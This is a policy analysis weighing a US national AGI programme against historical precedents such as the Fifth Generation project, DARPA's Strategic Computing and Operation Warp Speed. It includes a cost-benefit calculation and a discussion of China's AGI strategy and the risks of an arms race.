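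The historian Adam Tooze thinks the main difference is economic. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times column, Tooze (2026) describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state-run industrial policy. AI, by contrast, grew out of the technology behind search engines and advertising. Companies first paid for it from their own reserves and now rely on Wall Street as well. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze relays a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. A president could have cancelled the bomb with an order, but stopping AI development now would threaten many people's savings, which would make it harder to pause a national programme if its systems began to look dangerous.

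Martin and Halina do see one strong likeness to the atomic bomb project. Researchers who join a national AGI programme should probably expect as little say in what happens to the result as physicists had over the bomb. In the Franck Report of 1945, a group of physicists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb in war and predicted an arms race, but the government used it anyway.

Some of the conditions in the table seem helpful but unnecessary. Apollo succeeded without much secrecy. The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read all of human DNA, faced a commercial rival, Celera, from 1998. The project's leaders responded by speeding up the work.

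### The proposal to copy Apollo

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept the case for a large national programme but want it to resemble Apollo. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat now at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that a secret military programme would lose the public's trust, as nuclear power did through its association with weapons. They say it would also encourage a race to build power plants and data centres, the kind of project China does well.

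Their programme would be public and led by civilians. It would pay for safety research, new power stations, shared data, and help for schools and small businesses in using AI. It would also fund technical approaches that companies neglect, in case China finds a better method. This last idea is close to the portfolio of approaches RAND recommended.

But their plan lacks the single, clear goal that probably helped Apollo a great deal. Kennedy asked NASA to land a man on the Moon and bring him home before the end of the decade, so it could judge each decision by whether it served that goal. Chessen and Martell list seven objectives, and some, such as spreading AI through the economy, have no end point. These are reasonable aims for a government, but a programme that pursued all of them would be more like a new department than like Apollo.

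### Japan's bet on logic

Earlier attempts to build intelligent computers are a closer comparison than bomb or rocket programmes. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports an investment of ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) over ten years and a staff of around 100 young engineers.

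The goal was a new kind of computer that could reason with stored knowledge. The project's own *Aim of the Project* explains that its leaders chose logic programming as the core, in which people give the computer facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions. Given the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the computer can infer that Ann is Carla's grandmother. The engineers built special machines to make many such inferences in parallel.

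Judged by its own goals, the project did fairly well. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised its engineers for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for achieving enormous gains through parallel processing. Bibel worked in automated reasoning, so he was a sympathetic judge.

But few customers wanted the machines. Ordinary computers sold in far larger numbers and improved so quickly that special hardware soon lost its advantage. Japan's project also relied on writing knowledge down as rules, which is hard to do for much of what people know because most rules have exceptions and the exceptions have exceptions. Language models later avoided this problem by learning from examples. The project did produce research on parallel programming and train a generation of engineers.

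### DARPA's bet on expert systems

Japan's announcement alarmed Congress, and its concern helped DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, get money for its own programme. DARPA spent just over $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). The goal was machine intelligence, meaning computers that could see, hear, speak and reason.

Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, pictured it as a pyramid in which better chips would make better computers possible, and these would run better AI software. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for something more concrete, so he promised a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy.

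These applications depended heavily on expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. The Pilot's Associate was to combine five of them. The Good Science Project, a group concerned with science funding, describes a simulated flight in 1988 during which the system handled a stuck fuel valve and advised the pilot on evasive action. The system took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight. DARPA's planners expected faster computers to close the gap. Computers did get faster, but the project ended without a system that pilots could use in combat. DARPA also failed to get the general-purpose expert system it wanted, because researchers could not make the separate abilities work together.

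Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's main computing office in 1987, was not surprised. "If you don't have the idea," he said, "you can't create it by a crash program." He compared the search for AI to rowing to the Moon, which no number of rowers could do. Between 1987 and 1989 his office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million to less than $31 million. He put more effort into parallel computers and began funding some work on neural networks.

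Schwartz was right about expert systems, but nobody could have built a modern language model on the machines of the time. The Connection Machine CM2, one of the programme's best computers, sustained at most about 10 billion operations a second on large problems. At that speed, training GPT-4 would have taken more than 60 million years. DARPA therefore had both the wrong method and far too little computing power. Defenders of scaling can fairly say that today's developers are much less short of computing power.

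Some of the work was very useful. Speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded the targets set in 1983. A logistics program called DART helped to plan transport for the 1991 Gulf War, and by some accounts its value justified everything the programme spent on AI. DARPA also supported MOSIS, which manufactured chips designed by university researchers. The programme did much to advance the use of many processors in parallel, which is how developers now train all large models, though it is hard to say how much it contributed to today's chips.

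John Alic argues in *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, that calling the programme a failure would be misleading, because its aims were so varied and new military systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field. He also notes that 90% of the parallel computers built by Thinking Machines, the maker of the CM2, went to federal agencies or defence contractors. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994. A supplier can survive for years on government orders, so its survival doesn't show that anyone else wants its product.

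The programme's largest omission was computer networking, which its managers added only in the late 1980s. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, observes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in this period with almost no financial support. That understates the public contribution, since he worked at CERN, a public laboratory, and the internet grew out of earlier DARPA research. Still, the omission shows how badly a large programme can misjudge which part of its field is about to grow rapidly.

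### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Union began funding the Human Brain Project as one of its research flagships. The neuroscientist Henry Markram had promised to simulate a whole human brain within about ten years, using detailed models of individual cells. Many of his colleagues thought that scientists knew far too little about how the cells connect to do this. Hundreds of them signed a letter of protest in 2014, and a mediation committee later agreed that the project had raised unrealistic expectations and needed different management.

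The project's new leaders concentrated on shared research tools. When the project ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, nobody had simulated a human brain. Scientists still use its brain atlas and its online research platform, EBRAINS. The project also supported experimental computers modelled on nerve cells. Doctors have tested its models of individual patients' brains as an aid to epilepsy surgery.

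This is a looser comparison than the other two, because the project's main purpose was to understand the brain and its diseases. But its founders also hoped that imitating the brain closely would lead to better computers and AI. During the same ten years, companies made far more progress with neural networks that resemble the brain only slightly.

### How a single bet goes wrong

In each case the leaders chose a method early and then tied staff, contracts and equipment to it. The Japanese engineers designed their machines and their programming language for each other, so they could not easily abandon one and keep the other. DARPA bought computers specialised for LISP, a programming language popular in AI, just as researchers were moving to ordinary workstations. Meanwhile, other methods improved elsewhere, often because commercial customers were paying for them. A programme's leaders may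 see this and still hesitate to switch methods, since they would have to tell their funders that the original promise was wrong.

An AGI programme could switch most of its chips to another method, so its bigger risk would be committing most of its computing power to a single training run.

Fear of a rival encourages governments to commit early, and that fear has sometimes been mistaken. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts that in June 1942 Germany decided against rushing to build a bomb, because officials expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The Americans did not know this. Roland and Shiman report that some of Strategic Computing's own supporters thought Japan was on the wrong path even before the United States responded, and America's lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade. The Soviet Union, however, really was trying to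 reach the Moon. China is a serious competitor in AI, but Congress should still find out how close it is, and by what method, before paying for a race.

### The missing finish line

After the first test explosion in New Mexico in July 1945, everyone on the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded. Martin and Halina see no equivalent for AGI. Even scientists who study animals struggle to agree on what counts as general intelligence or how to test for it.

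This would mean that managers could not easily tell which of two approaches was closer to the goal, and Congress would not know when to stop paying. Thórisson predicts that the people in charge would redefine their terms and present whatever they had built as AGI. OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era" suggests that this worry is reasonable, as does DARPA's experience. DARPA quietly replaced machine intelligence with high-performance computing as its goal, and Congress never asked it to explain what had happened.

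A programme could set its own test of success. DARPA had numerical targets for speech recognition, such as understanding 10,000 words in an office or 500 in a noisy place, and speech became one of its most successful areas. But precise targets can also mislead. DARPA got good speech recognition and fast parallel computers, which together did not amount to the intelligent machine it had promised.

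A test for AGI should therefore cover whole jobs as well as separate skills. Congress could require a system to do a year's work in each of a hundred occupations and have experienced people from each occupation judge the results. The contractors should not see the tasks in advance. Such a test would be slow, and people would argue about which occupations to include, but it would cost very little compared with a programme that had no agreed end.

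### Operation Warp Speed and patient funding

Governments have had successes more recent than Apollo. The United States launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to speed up vaccines against Covid, and had committed roughly $18 billion to it by the end of the year. New vaccines had usually taken many years, but regulators authorised two that December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

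The programme backed six main candidates based on three technologies. The government paid for manufacturing to start before the trials had finished, and used the Defense Production Act to give suppliers' orders priority. It missed its target of 300 million doses by January 2021, and two of the six vaccines never received American authorisation. Because it had spread its money across several candidates, these failures did not cause the whole programme to fail.

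Warp Speed had the two advantages that an AGI programme lacks. Scientists had learned from earlier coronaviruses which protein a vaccine should target, and a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers would show whether it worked. But as in AI today, competing private companies did most of the work. This supports the Commission's idea of contracts with several companies more than Aschenbrenner's idea of merging them, at least for problems where the science is ready.

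Today's neural networks owe more to patient funding than to any crash programme. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began supporting a small group led by Geoffrey Hinton, when most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks. DARPA had also paid for some early work. In the late 1980s a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University learned to steer an experimental vehicle supported by Strategic Computing. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons of the atomic bomb project were talent and steady research funding, and that China is now applying them while America risks forgetting them.

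### What a handful of cases can show

Congress cannot use these examples to estimate the odds that an AGI programme would succeed. Even if the three computing projects were a random sample, they would be weak evidence, because a type of programme that succeeds 63% of the time will still fail three times in a row about once in 20. The projects were also far smaller, costing about $2 billion in total without adjusting for inflation, or less than 0.3% of Berg and Ho's $732 billion. Their leaders also had no evidence like today's that adding computing power steadily makes a system more capable.

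Levin and Maas list five projects as the closest precedents, all of them successes: the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and two large physics experiments. They see no compelling reason to expect AGI to be different. Strategic Computing appears only in a footnote, as a case where DARPA wrongly believed it had reached the runway. They add that if nine such attempts came too early and the tenth worked, the possibility would still have been worth taking seriously. That is true, but at Berg and Ho's price the nine failures would cost $6.6 trillion.

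The cases are more useful for showing how these programmes go wrong. Congress could release money in stages, reserve some of it for rival methods and decide how to judge success before any contracts are signed. Roland and Shiman also think Congress should require a review whenever it pays for a project on this scale. They draw on their own experience, since DARPA commissioned their history but never gave them full access to its records, and its support ended before they had finished.

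## What public money would add, and whether it would be worth it

A national AGI effort would probably add less than its budget suggests, because some of what it achieved would have happened without it. Companies already spend far more on AI than the programme would, and while chips are scarce, most of those the government bought would otherwise have gone to other buyers. The government's most distinctive contribution would be to pool computing power that competing companies keep separate. Whether this would justify spending $732 billion depends mainly on how much sooner AGI would arrive and on what a rushed effort might provoke.

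### What only a government could do

Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the companies' existing chips would bring scaling forward by about a year. The companies could hardly do this themselves, because they are rivals, an agreement to merge their machines would probably run into antitrust law, and each needs most of its chips for its own customers.

The one-year figure assumes that the largest training run would otherwise grow about fivefold a year. Since mid-2025 the largest run has grown only about 2.2-fold a year, and at that pace pooling would save nearly two years. But the slower growth is also a reason to doubt the value of a giant run. The leading companies had enough chips to train something much larger than Astra, and they chose to use them for experiments and customers instead.

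Priority orders for turbines and transformers would mostly make other buyers wait. Loans and purchase guarantees for the factories that make this equipment would do more to increase supply, because manufacturers hesitate to expand for a boom that may end before a new factory opens.

Security is a better argument for government involvement. A company can encrypt its models and vet its staff, but it has no intelligence service to tell it who is trying to break in. The government also has data that nobody else can supply. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of an exercise in which participants had to respond to an invented Chinese AGI programme. Some suggested giving American laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. It is unclear how much a model would learn from that data, but sharing it and improving security would both cost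 far less than an Apollo-sized budget.

Governments can also fund research that has no prospect of revenue for ten years, as Canada did for neural networks. Each public dollar probably adds the most here, because investors fund so little of this research. But such research needs only a small part of $732 billion, and it is poorly suited to a three-year crash programme.

### What the programme could displace

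Berg and Ho's programme would need a little under a year of the world's output of AI chips. If the government bought them during a shortage of memory and packaging, it would take nearly every chip from a company that had planned to use it. Its purchases would displace fewer private ones later, as manufacturers expanded production.

Public money can also replace private money even when nothing is scarce. If the federal government signs a multiyear contract for a campus that Microsoft was going to build anyway, Microsoft gains a guaranteed customer but the country gets no extra capacity. Congress could reduce the problem by paying only for capacity beyond a company's published plans, but companies would then have a reason to publish smaller plans.

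Higher chip prices would hurt every other buyer. If Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spend the same share of their capital spending on servers and networking as Google (about 65%), a 10% price rise would make the four companies pay about $47 billion more a year for the same machines. Most of that would go to the shareholders of Nvidia and its suppliers.

A merged project would also have fewer independent teams. DeepSeek had a good reasoning model four months after OpenAI's first, and a single national laboratory would be under less pressure to respond so quickly. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that if the government oversteps in its dealings with the laboratories, it would slow innovation and make other countries trust American technology less. Adam Thierer makes a broader case against central control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial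 Intelligence* (2026), noting that every major technological revolution has brought calls for it.

Governments seldom need to own the industries behind their weapons. Private companies make the electricity, steel and jet engines that a bomber depends on, and the Pentagon keeps only the last few steps secret. If AI is a general input like electricity or steel, the armed forces could buy ordinary models and protect their own applications. The comparison fails if the finished model is the weapon, as Aschenbrenner fears, because a spy who copied its parameters would have nearly the whole weapon.

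Federal purchasing is also slow. In 2018 the Pentagon asked for bids on JEDI, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It chose Microsoft, Amazon challenged the decision in court, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. A similar dispute over an AGI programme would use up more time than Berg and Ho expect the programme to gain.

The Commission's plan would leave several companies competing, so it would avoid some of these losses but give up most of the benefit of pooling.

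### A break-even calculation

The calculation below is an illustration, because nobody knows its most important inputs. Let C be the cost of the programme, T the number of years by which it would bring AGI forward if it worked, and q the probability that it works. V is the value to the country of having AGI one year earlier. The expected benefit is q × T × V, so the programme pays for itself if

V > C / (q × T)

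Berg and Ho's programme would cost $732 billion and put computing power about two years ahead of its trend. If success also brought AGI two years sooner, each of those years would have to be worth more than $366 billion divided by the chance of success to justify the cost. That threshold is $732 billion, or 2.4% of US GDP, if the chance is 50%, and $3.7 trillion, or 12% of GDP, if it is 10%.

| Assumption | Years gained | Net cost | Value needed per year, q = 0.5 | Value needed per year, q = 0.1 |
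|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | $732 billion | $732 billion (2.4% of GDP) | $3.7 trillion (12%) |
| Displacement halves the gain | 1 | $732 billion | $1.5 trillion (4.8%) | $7.3 trillion (24%) |
| Better algorithms come no sooner | 1.2 | $732 billion | $1.2 trillion (4%) | $6.1 trillion (20%) |
| Half the money survives as usable hardware | 2 | $366 billion | $366 billion (1.2%) | $1.8 trillion (6%) |
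| One more percentage point of risk of a disaster costing a year's GDP | 2 | $1.04 trillion | $1.04 trillion (3.4%) | $5.2 trillion (17%) |
| Existing chips pooled for one run | 1 | $140 billion | $280 billion (0.9%) | $1.4 trillion (4.6%) |

The displacement row includes the full cost to taxpayers. The country would lose less, because companies would keep the money that public funding replaced and could invest it elsewhere. In effect, taxpayers would be giving part of the budget to shareholders.

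The third row allows for AI improving through better algorithms as well as more computing. On Epoch AI's figures, two years' growth in training compute is equivalent to only about 1.2 years of overall progress if algorithms improve at their usual pace. A programme that also used its chips for experiments could speed up algorithmic progress, and would then gain more than 1.2 years.

Counting the hardware's remaining value improves the result considerably. If the government bought chips evenly over three years and wrote them off over four, as Berg and Ho assume for existing hardware, the chips would still be worth about half the programme's total cost at the end. The government could use them for science or sell them, though selling so many at once would lower their price.

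The result depends most on the assumed harm. The table assumes that a disaster would cost one year's GDP. If it cost 30 years' GDP, one extra percentage point of risk would raise the value needed at q = 0.5 to 32% of GDP. Someone who fears human extinction would use an even larger loss. A careful public programme might instead reduce the risk if companies would otherwise race to deploy unsafe systems, and that reduction would count as a benefit.

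The option in the last row is the cheapest because the government would borrow the chips. In Berg and Ho's second estimate, American companies buy about $690 billion of hardware over three years. Assuming a four-year life, that hardware would lose about 7% of its value, or $47 billion, over 100 days. I tripled that figure to compensate the owners for lost business.

 That would pay for a single training run, and a permanent pool would cost much more.

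A realistic q may be closer to 0.1 than to 0.5. Suppose each of three conditions has an even chance of holding: existing methods are enough for AGI, the programme finishes on time, and a lack of computing power is what is delaying AGI. Then q is 0.125, and each year gained must be worth $2.9 trillion, or nearly 10% of GDP. If companies reached AGI before the programme had its chips, the programme would not bring AGI forward at all.

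### What an earlier year might be worth

If AGI eventually raised output by 10%, getting it a year sooner would give the country one extra year of that gain. Ignoring interest, V is therefore roughly equal to the eventual yearly gain.

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US GDP by less than 2% over ten years (Potlogea and Ho, 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux*). A 2% gain would be worth about $610 billion a year, and at that value the programme would fail the test in the starting case even if it had a 50% chance of success. But Acemoglu assumed that AI would profitably take over only about 5% of work in that decade, so he was forecasting a future without AGI. His forecast is better evidence about whether AGI will come soon than about what it would be worth.

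At the other extreme is GATE, a model that Epoch AI built to simulate an economy as AI takes over its work. It runs in a loop:

1. Investment buys chips and pays for research, which makes both hardware and algorithms more efficient.
2. Models trained with more computing power can do a larger share of all tasks, and the remaining chips run "digital workers" that do them.
3. The economy produces more, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

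In the model Potlogea and Ho use, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. With the default settings, the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of the world's output. The planner would invest this much because the potential gains are so large, given that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing far too little in AI.

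They also caution against reading the model's numbers as precise predictions. Its default settings produce world economic growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The hosts of a podcast, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, were also astonished by that figure. More cautious settings, in which investors are unsure how much work AI can do and displaced workers cannot change jobs, still give growth of 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks. With that growth, bringing AI forward by a year would be worth enough to pass almost every version of the test in the table.

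However, GATE gives little support to a public programme in particular. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), explains that the model uses a single planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about markets, so the model has no competing companies for a government to help or displace. It does have an optional setting for spillovers, in which developers capture only part of the value they create, the usual economic reason for subsidising research. Potlogea and Ho found that this setting barely changed investment in 2025. Investors' uncertainty mattered more, and together the two reduced optimal investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. A government could overcome that uncertainty only by being more confident than investors, which it has no obvious reason to be.

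The model also takes for granted much of what critics dispute. According to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the article introducing it, the model assumes that any task can be automated with enough computing power and innovation, and that AI can replace people at physical work without robots. It also ignores shortages of training data. But it leaves out advances in other technologies too, which would make growth faster.

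Potlogea and Ho argue more convincingly against confidence in either direction. Suppose there is a 10% chance that getting AGI a year earlier is worth half of GDP and a 90% chance that it is worth 2%. The average is 6.8%, which is easily enough at q = 0.5 but not at q = 0.1. Most of that average comes from the unlikely case, so the economic argument for the programme depends on how likely one thinks explosive growth is.

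### Whether China is running the same race

The Commission's main argument was about security. If China would otherwise reach AGI first, an earlier American system might be worth far more than its effect on GDP. Yet the journalist Garrison Lovely found no evidence in the Commission's report for Helberg's claim that China was racing towards AGI. The report's 793 pages contain only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages recommending an American programme. Lovely compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, though it turned out to have four while the United States had dozens.

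Lovely also listed technical mistakes, such as references to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed. These show carelessness but have no bearing on China's intentions. His own evidence was thin too, since it included a Chinese plan from 2017 and official statements that would not reveal a secret programme. But the burden of proof was on the Commission, because it was asking for a Manhattan Project.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* later made the best case for that view. Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed an institute for general AI in 2020. In 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths" to AGI, and Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI with subsidies for winning projects. Shanghai followed in 2025 with a programme covering several routes to AGI. The Jamestown Foundation concludes that AGI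 is a top priority for the Communist Party, which treats frontier research and wide use of AI as parts of one strategy.

Some of this evidence requires a generous reading. The foundation acknowledges that Xi Jinping's 2018 speech on AI did not use the term, and it describes his 2025 remarks as a "tacit endorsement". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that the Chinese term can mean "general artificial intelligence", without the connotations of AGI in English. China's plan for 2026–2030 does call for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", but that is one cautious phrase in a plan mostly about putting AI to work.

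Spending seems to follow the same priorities. State funding favours industrial automation over cutting-edge research, according to Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI in Its New Five-Year* (2026). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Chinese developers talk less about AGI than their American rivals do, with exceptions such as the founder of DeepSeek and the head of Alibaba. Anthropic, which competes with these companies, says the Communist Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power and puts Beijing's spending in the tens of billions of dollars, which is a small fraction of $732 billion.

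*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives what seems the fairest summary: AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley. This could change quickly. In November 2026, jacquesthibs reported in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". China may also be trying routes that would be harder to notice. According to CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, Wuhan is testing AI agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings, with plans to extend the scheme nationwide.

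China can be a serious competitor without a Manhattan Project. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that most experts he spoke to put China's best models about half a year behind America's, on a fraction of the investment. He also cites a forecast that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. If electricity becomes the main limit on AI, China could catch up. Adding generating capacity faster would then be a sensible American response, whether or not Congress funds an AGI programme.

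A country that built AGI first could still lose the competition. CNAS argues that it would have to turn AGI into wealth or military strength by using it for valuable tasks at a reasonable cost. China aims to use AI across 90% of its economy by 2030, and it might gain more from a slightly weaker system than the United States would from a better one that few organisations had adopted.

### What rivals might do, and the danger of the race

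A public declaration that the United States meant to dominate AI could itself create the race the Commission feared. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would act before the outcome was settled. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, quotes the three writers' warning that such a push "risks prompting hostile countermeasures and escalating tensions". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

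"Superintelligence Strategy" calls its alternative to a national AGI project Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, using methods that range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would try. A national programme on one 18.5 GW site would be an obvious target. Dividing it among a dozen sites would make it harder to destroy but easier to infiltrate.

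This kind of deterrence is less dependable than nuclear deterrence because a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a state would have to guess when a rival's AI research had become threatening. If progress came mainly from better software, there might also be no single building to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to a system based on threats of attack and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. These objections weaken MAIM as a policy, but the warning about the programme still holds. A rival that misjudged the danger might attack too early, and the break-even calculation should include the cost of such an attack.

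Predd and colleagues report that people in RAND's exercise wanted a more aggressive response, including shortcuts around the government's normal procedures, if they thought the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see that belief as a danger in itself, because it drives countries into an all-out race. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, whichever country is ahead.

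The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the race would be disastrous even without sabotage, and calls it a "suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024). He expects AGI to take over AI research and improve itself very quickly. He argues that nobody has a reliable way to control such a system or give it suitable goals, and that countries in a race would not stop to find one. He would instead build "tool AI" for uses such as medicine, education and defence.

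The speed of self-improvement is less certain than Tegmark suggests, and his accusation that the Commission committed scientific fraud is unfair, because a careless recommendation is not fraud. But his point about incentives is strong. Supporters of the programme can reply that companies are already racing and that a government might be more careful. That reply works only if the programme slows the companies or brings them under control, which the Commission did not propose. If Tegmark is right, reaching AGI a year earlier would do more harm than good, and the programme would be a mistake even if it cost nothing.

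Cooperation between the United States and China may be less far-fetched than it was in 2024. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, as jacquesthibs recounts. Days earlier, the Communist Party's theoretical journal had warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. China's official record of the meeting adds little detail, so it is too soon to know what the agreement means. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to show how shared risks could make cooperation between the two countries possible. A crash programme would make that harder.

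### Who benefits from the goal

Some critics think AGI is popular as a goal because it attracts money. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender regard it as a vague term that helps technology executives collect investment and public spending while avoiding accountability. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) notes that Microsoft and OpenAI once defined AGI by whether a system could make $100 billion in profit. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that might solve any problem seems to deserve priority over everything else. Its example is Schmidt's suggestion that AI will deal with climate change, which presents the emissions of data centres as an investment.

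Companies have also cited a race with China when asking for more energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data, according to The Wire China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* acknowledges that some people who promote the race sincerely believe in it, while others want contracts and looser rules.

A claim can be true whatever the speaker's motives, and Hanna and Bender underestimate the technology. They describe chatbots as programs that predict words, but that explains little about systems that have solved open problems in mathematics. Companies have also risked huge sums of their own money on AI, which they would be unlikely to do if AGI were only a way to get subsidies. The criticism applies best to the terms of a deal. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments has good reason to welcome a long federal contract,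 because taxpayers would then share its losses if demand fell short.

Taxpayers could ask for a share of the profits in return. In June 2026 Trump said he was open to partial government ownership of AI companies, an idea he shares with Senator Bernie Sanders (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). A stake would recover some of the programme's cost if the programme succeeded, but it would also give the government a financial interest in companies it is supposed to regulate.

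### Other uses for the money

The most direct alternative to a national AGI effort is to spread existing AI through the economy. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the competition with China as a marathon to adopt AI, whereas security officials imagine a sprint. Wider adoption would bring benefits even if AGI were never built. But companies already sell AI to anyone who can use it profitably, so public money would add most where the market works badly, such as in schools, small firms and government offices.

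Shared computing for researchers would be cheap by comparison. 1% of Berg and Ho's budget would buy about 290,000 H100-equivalents at $25,000 each, somewhat more than OpenAI used to train Astra. University scientists could use them to check companies' claims and try methods that no company funds. The rival approaches that RAND recommended in 2025 would need a similarly small share of the budget.

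Safety research has a particularly good claim to public money, because a company that makes AI safer bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. It would also be useful in more possible futures. If companies build AGI without help, safety work reduces the harm, and if the government later starts its own programme, that programme will need the results. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, name two conditions for benefiting from AI at all, neither of which follows from having a larger model: people must keep real control over their lives alongside AI, and relations between countries must be stable enough to allow this.

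RAND's September 2026 strategy, which Clark summarises, combines several of these uses. It is called "Freedom of Action", and it would have the government pay for safety work, for ways to monitor advanced AI and verify agreements, for modernised security agencies, and for plans to handle emergencies. Five uncertainties would determine what to do next:

- how close AI is to becoming too dangerous
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist
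- whether countries can agree to hold back
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether governments can suppress a dangerous programme

A programme like the Commission's makes most sense if a decisive lead is possible and the danger is not close. If the danger is close, the money should go towards gaining time and building defences. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares current American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) look for "no-regret" steps that would make sense under very different strategies.

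Keeping options open can reduce the programme's benefit by delaying it. Suppose getting AGI a year earlier is worth $1.5 trillion, and q is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. A government that committed $732 billion at once could expect a net gain of $168 billion. If it first spent $20 billion to find out which q was right, and went ahead only if the answer was 0.5, it could expect a net gain of $364 billion. But if finding out took long enough to cut the time the programme saved from two years to a year and a half, the expected net gain would fall to about $177 billion, only slightly more than from starting at once.
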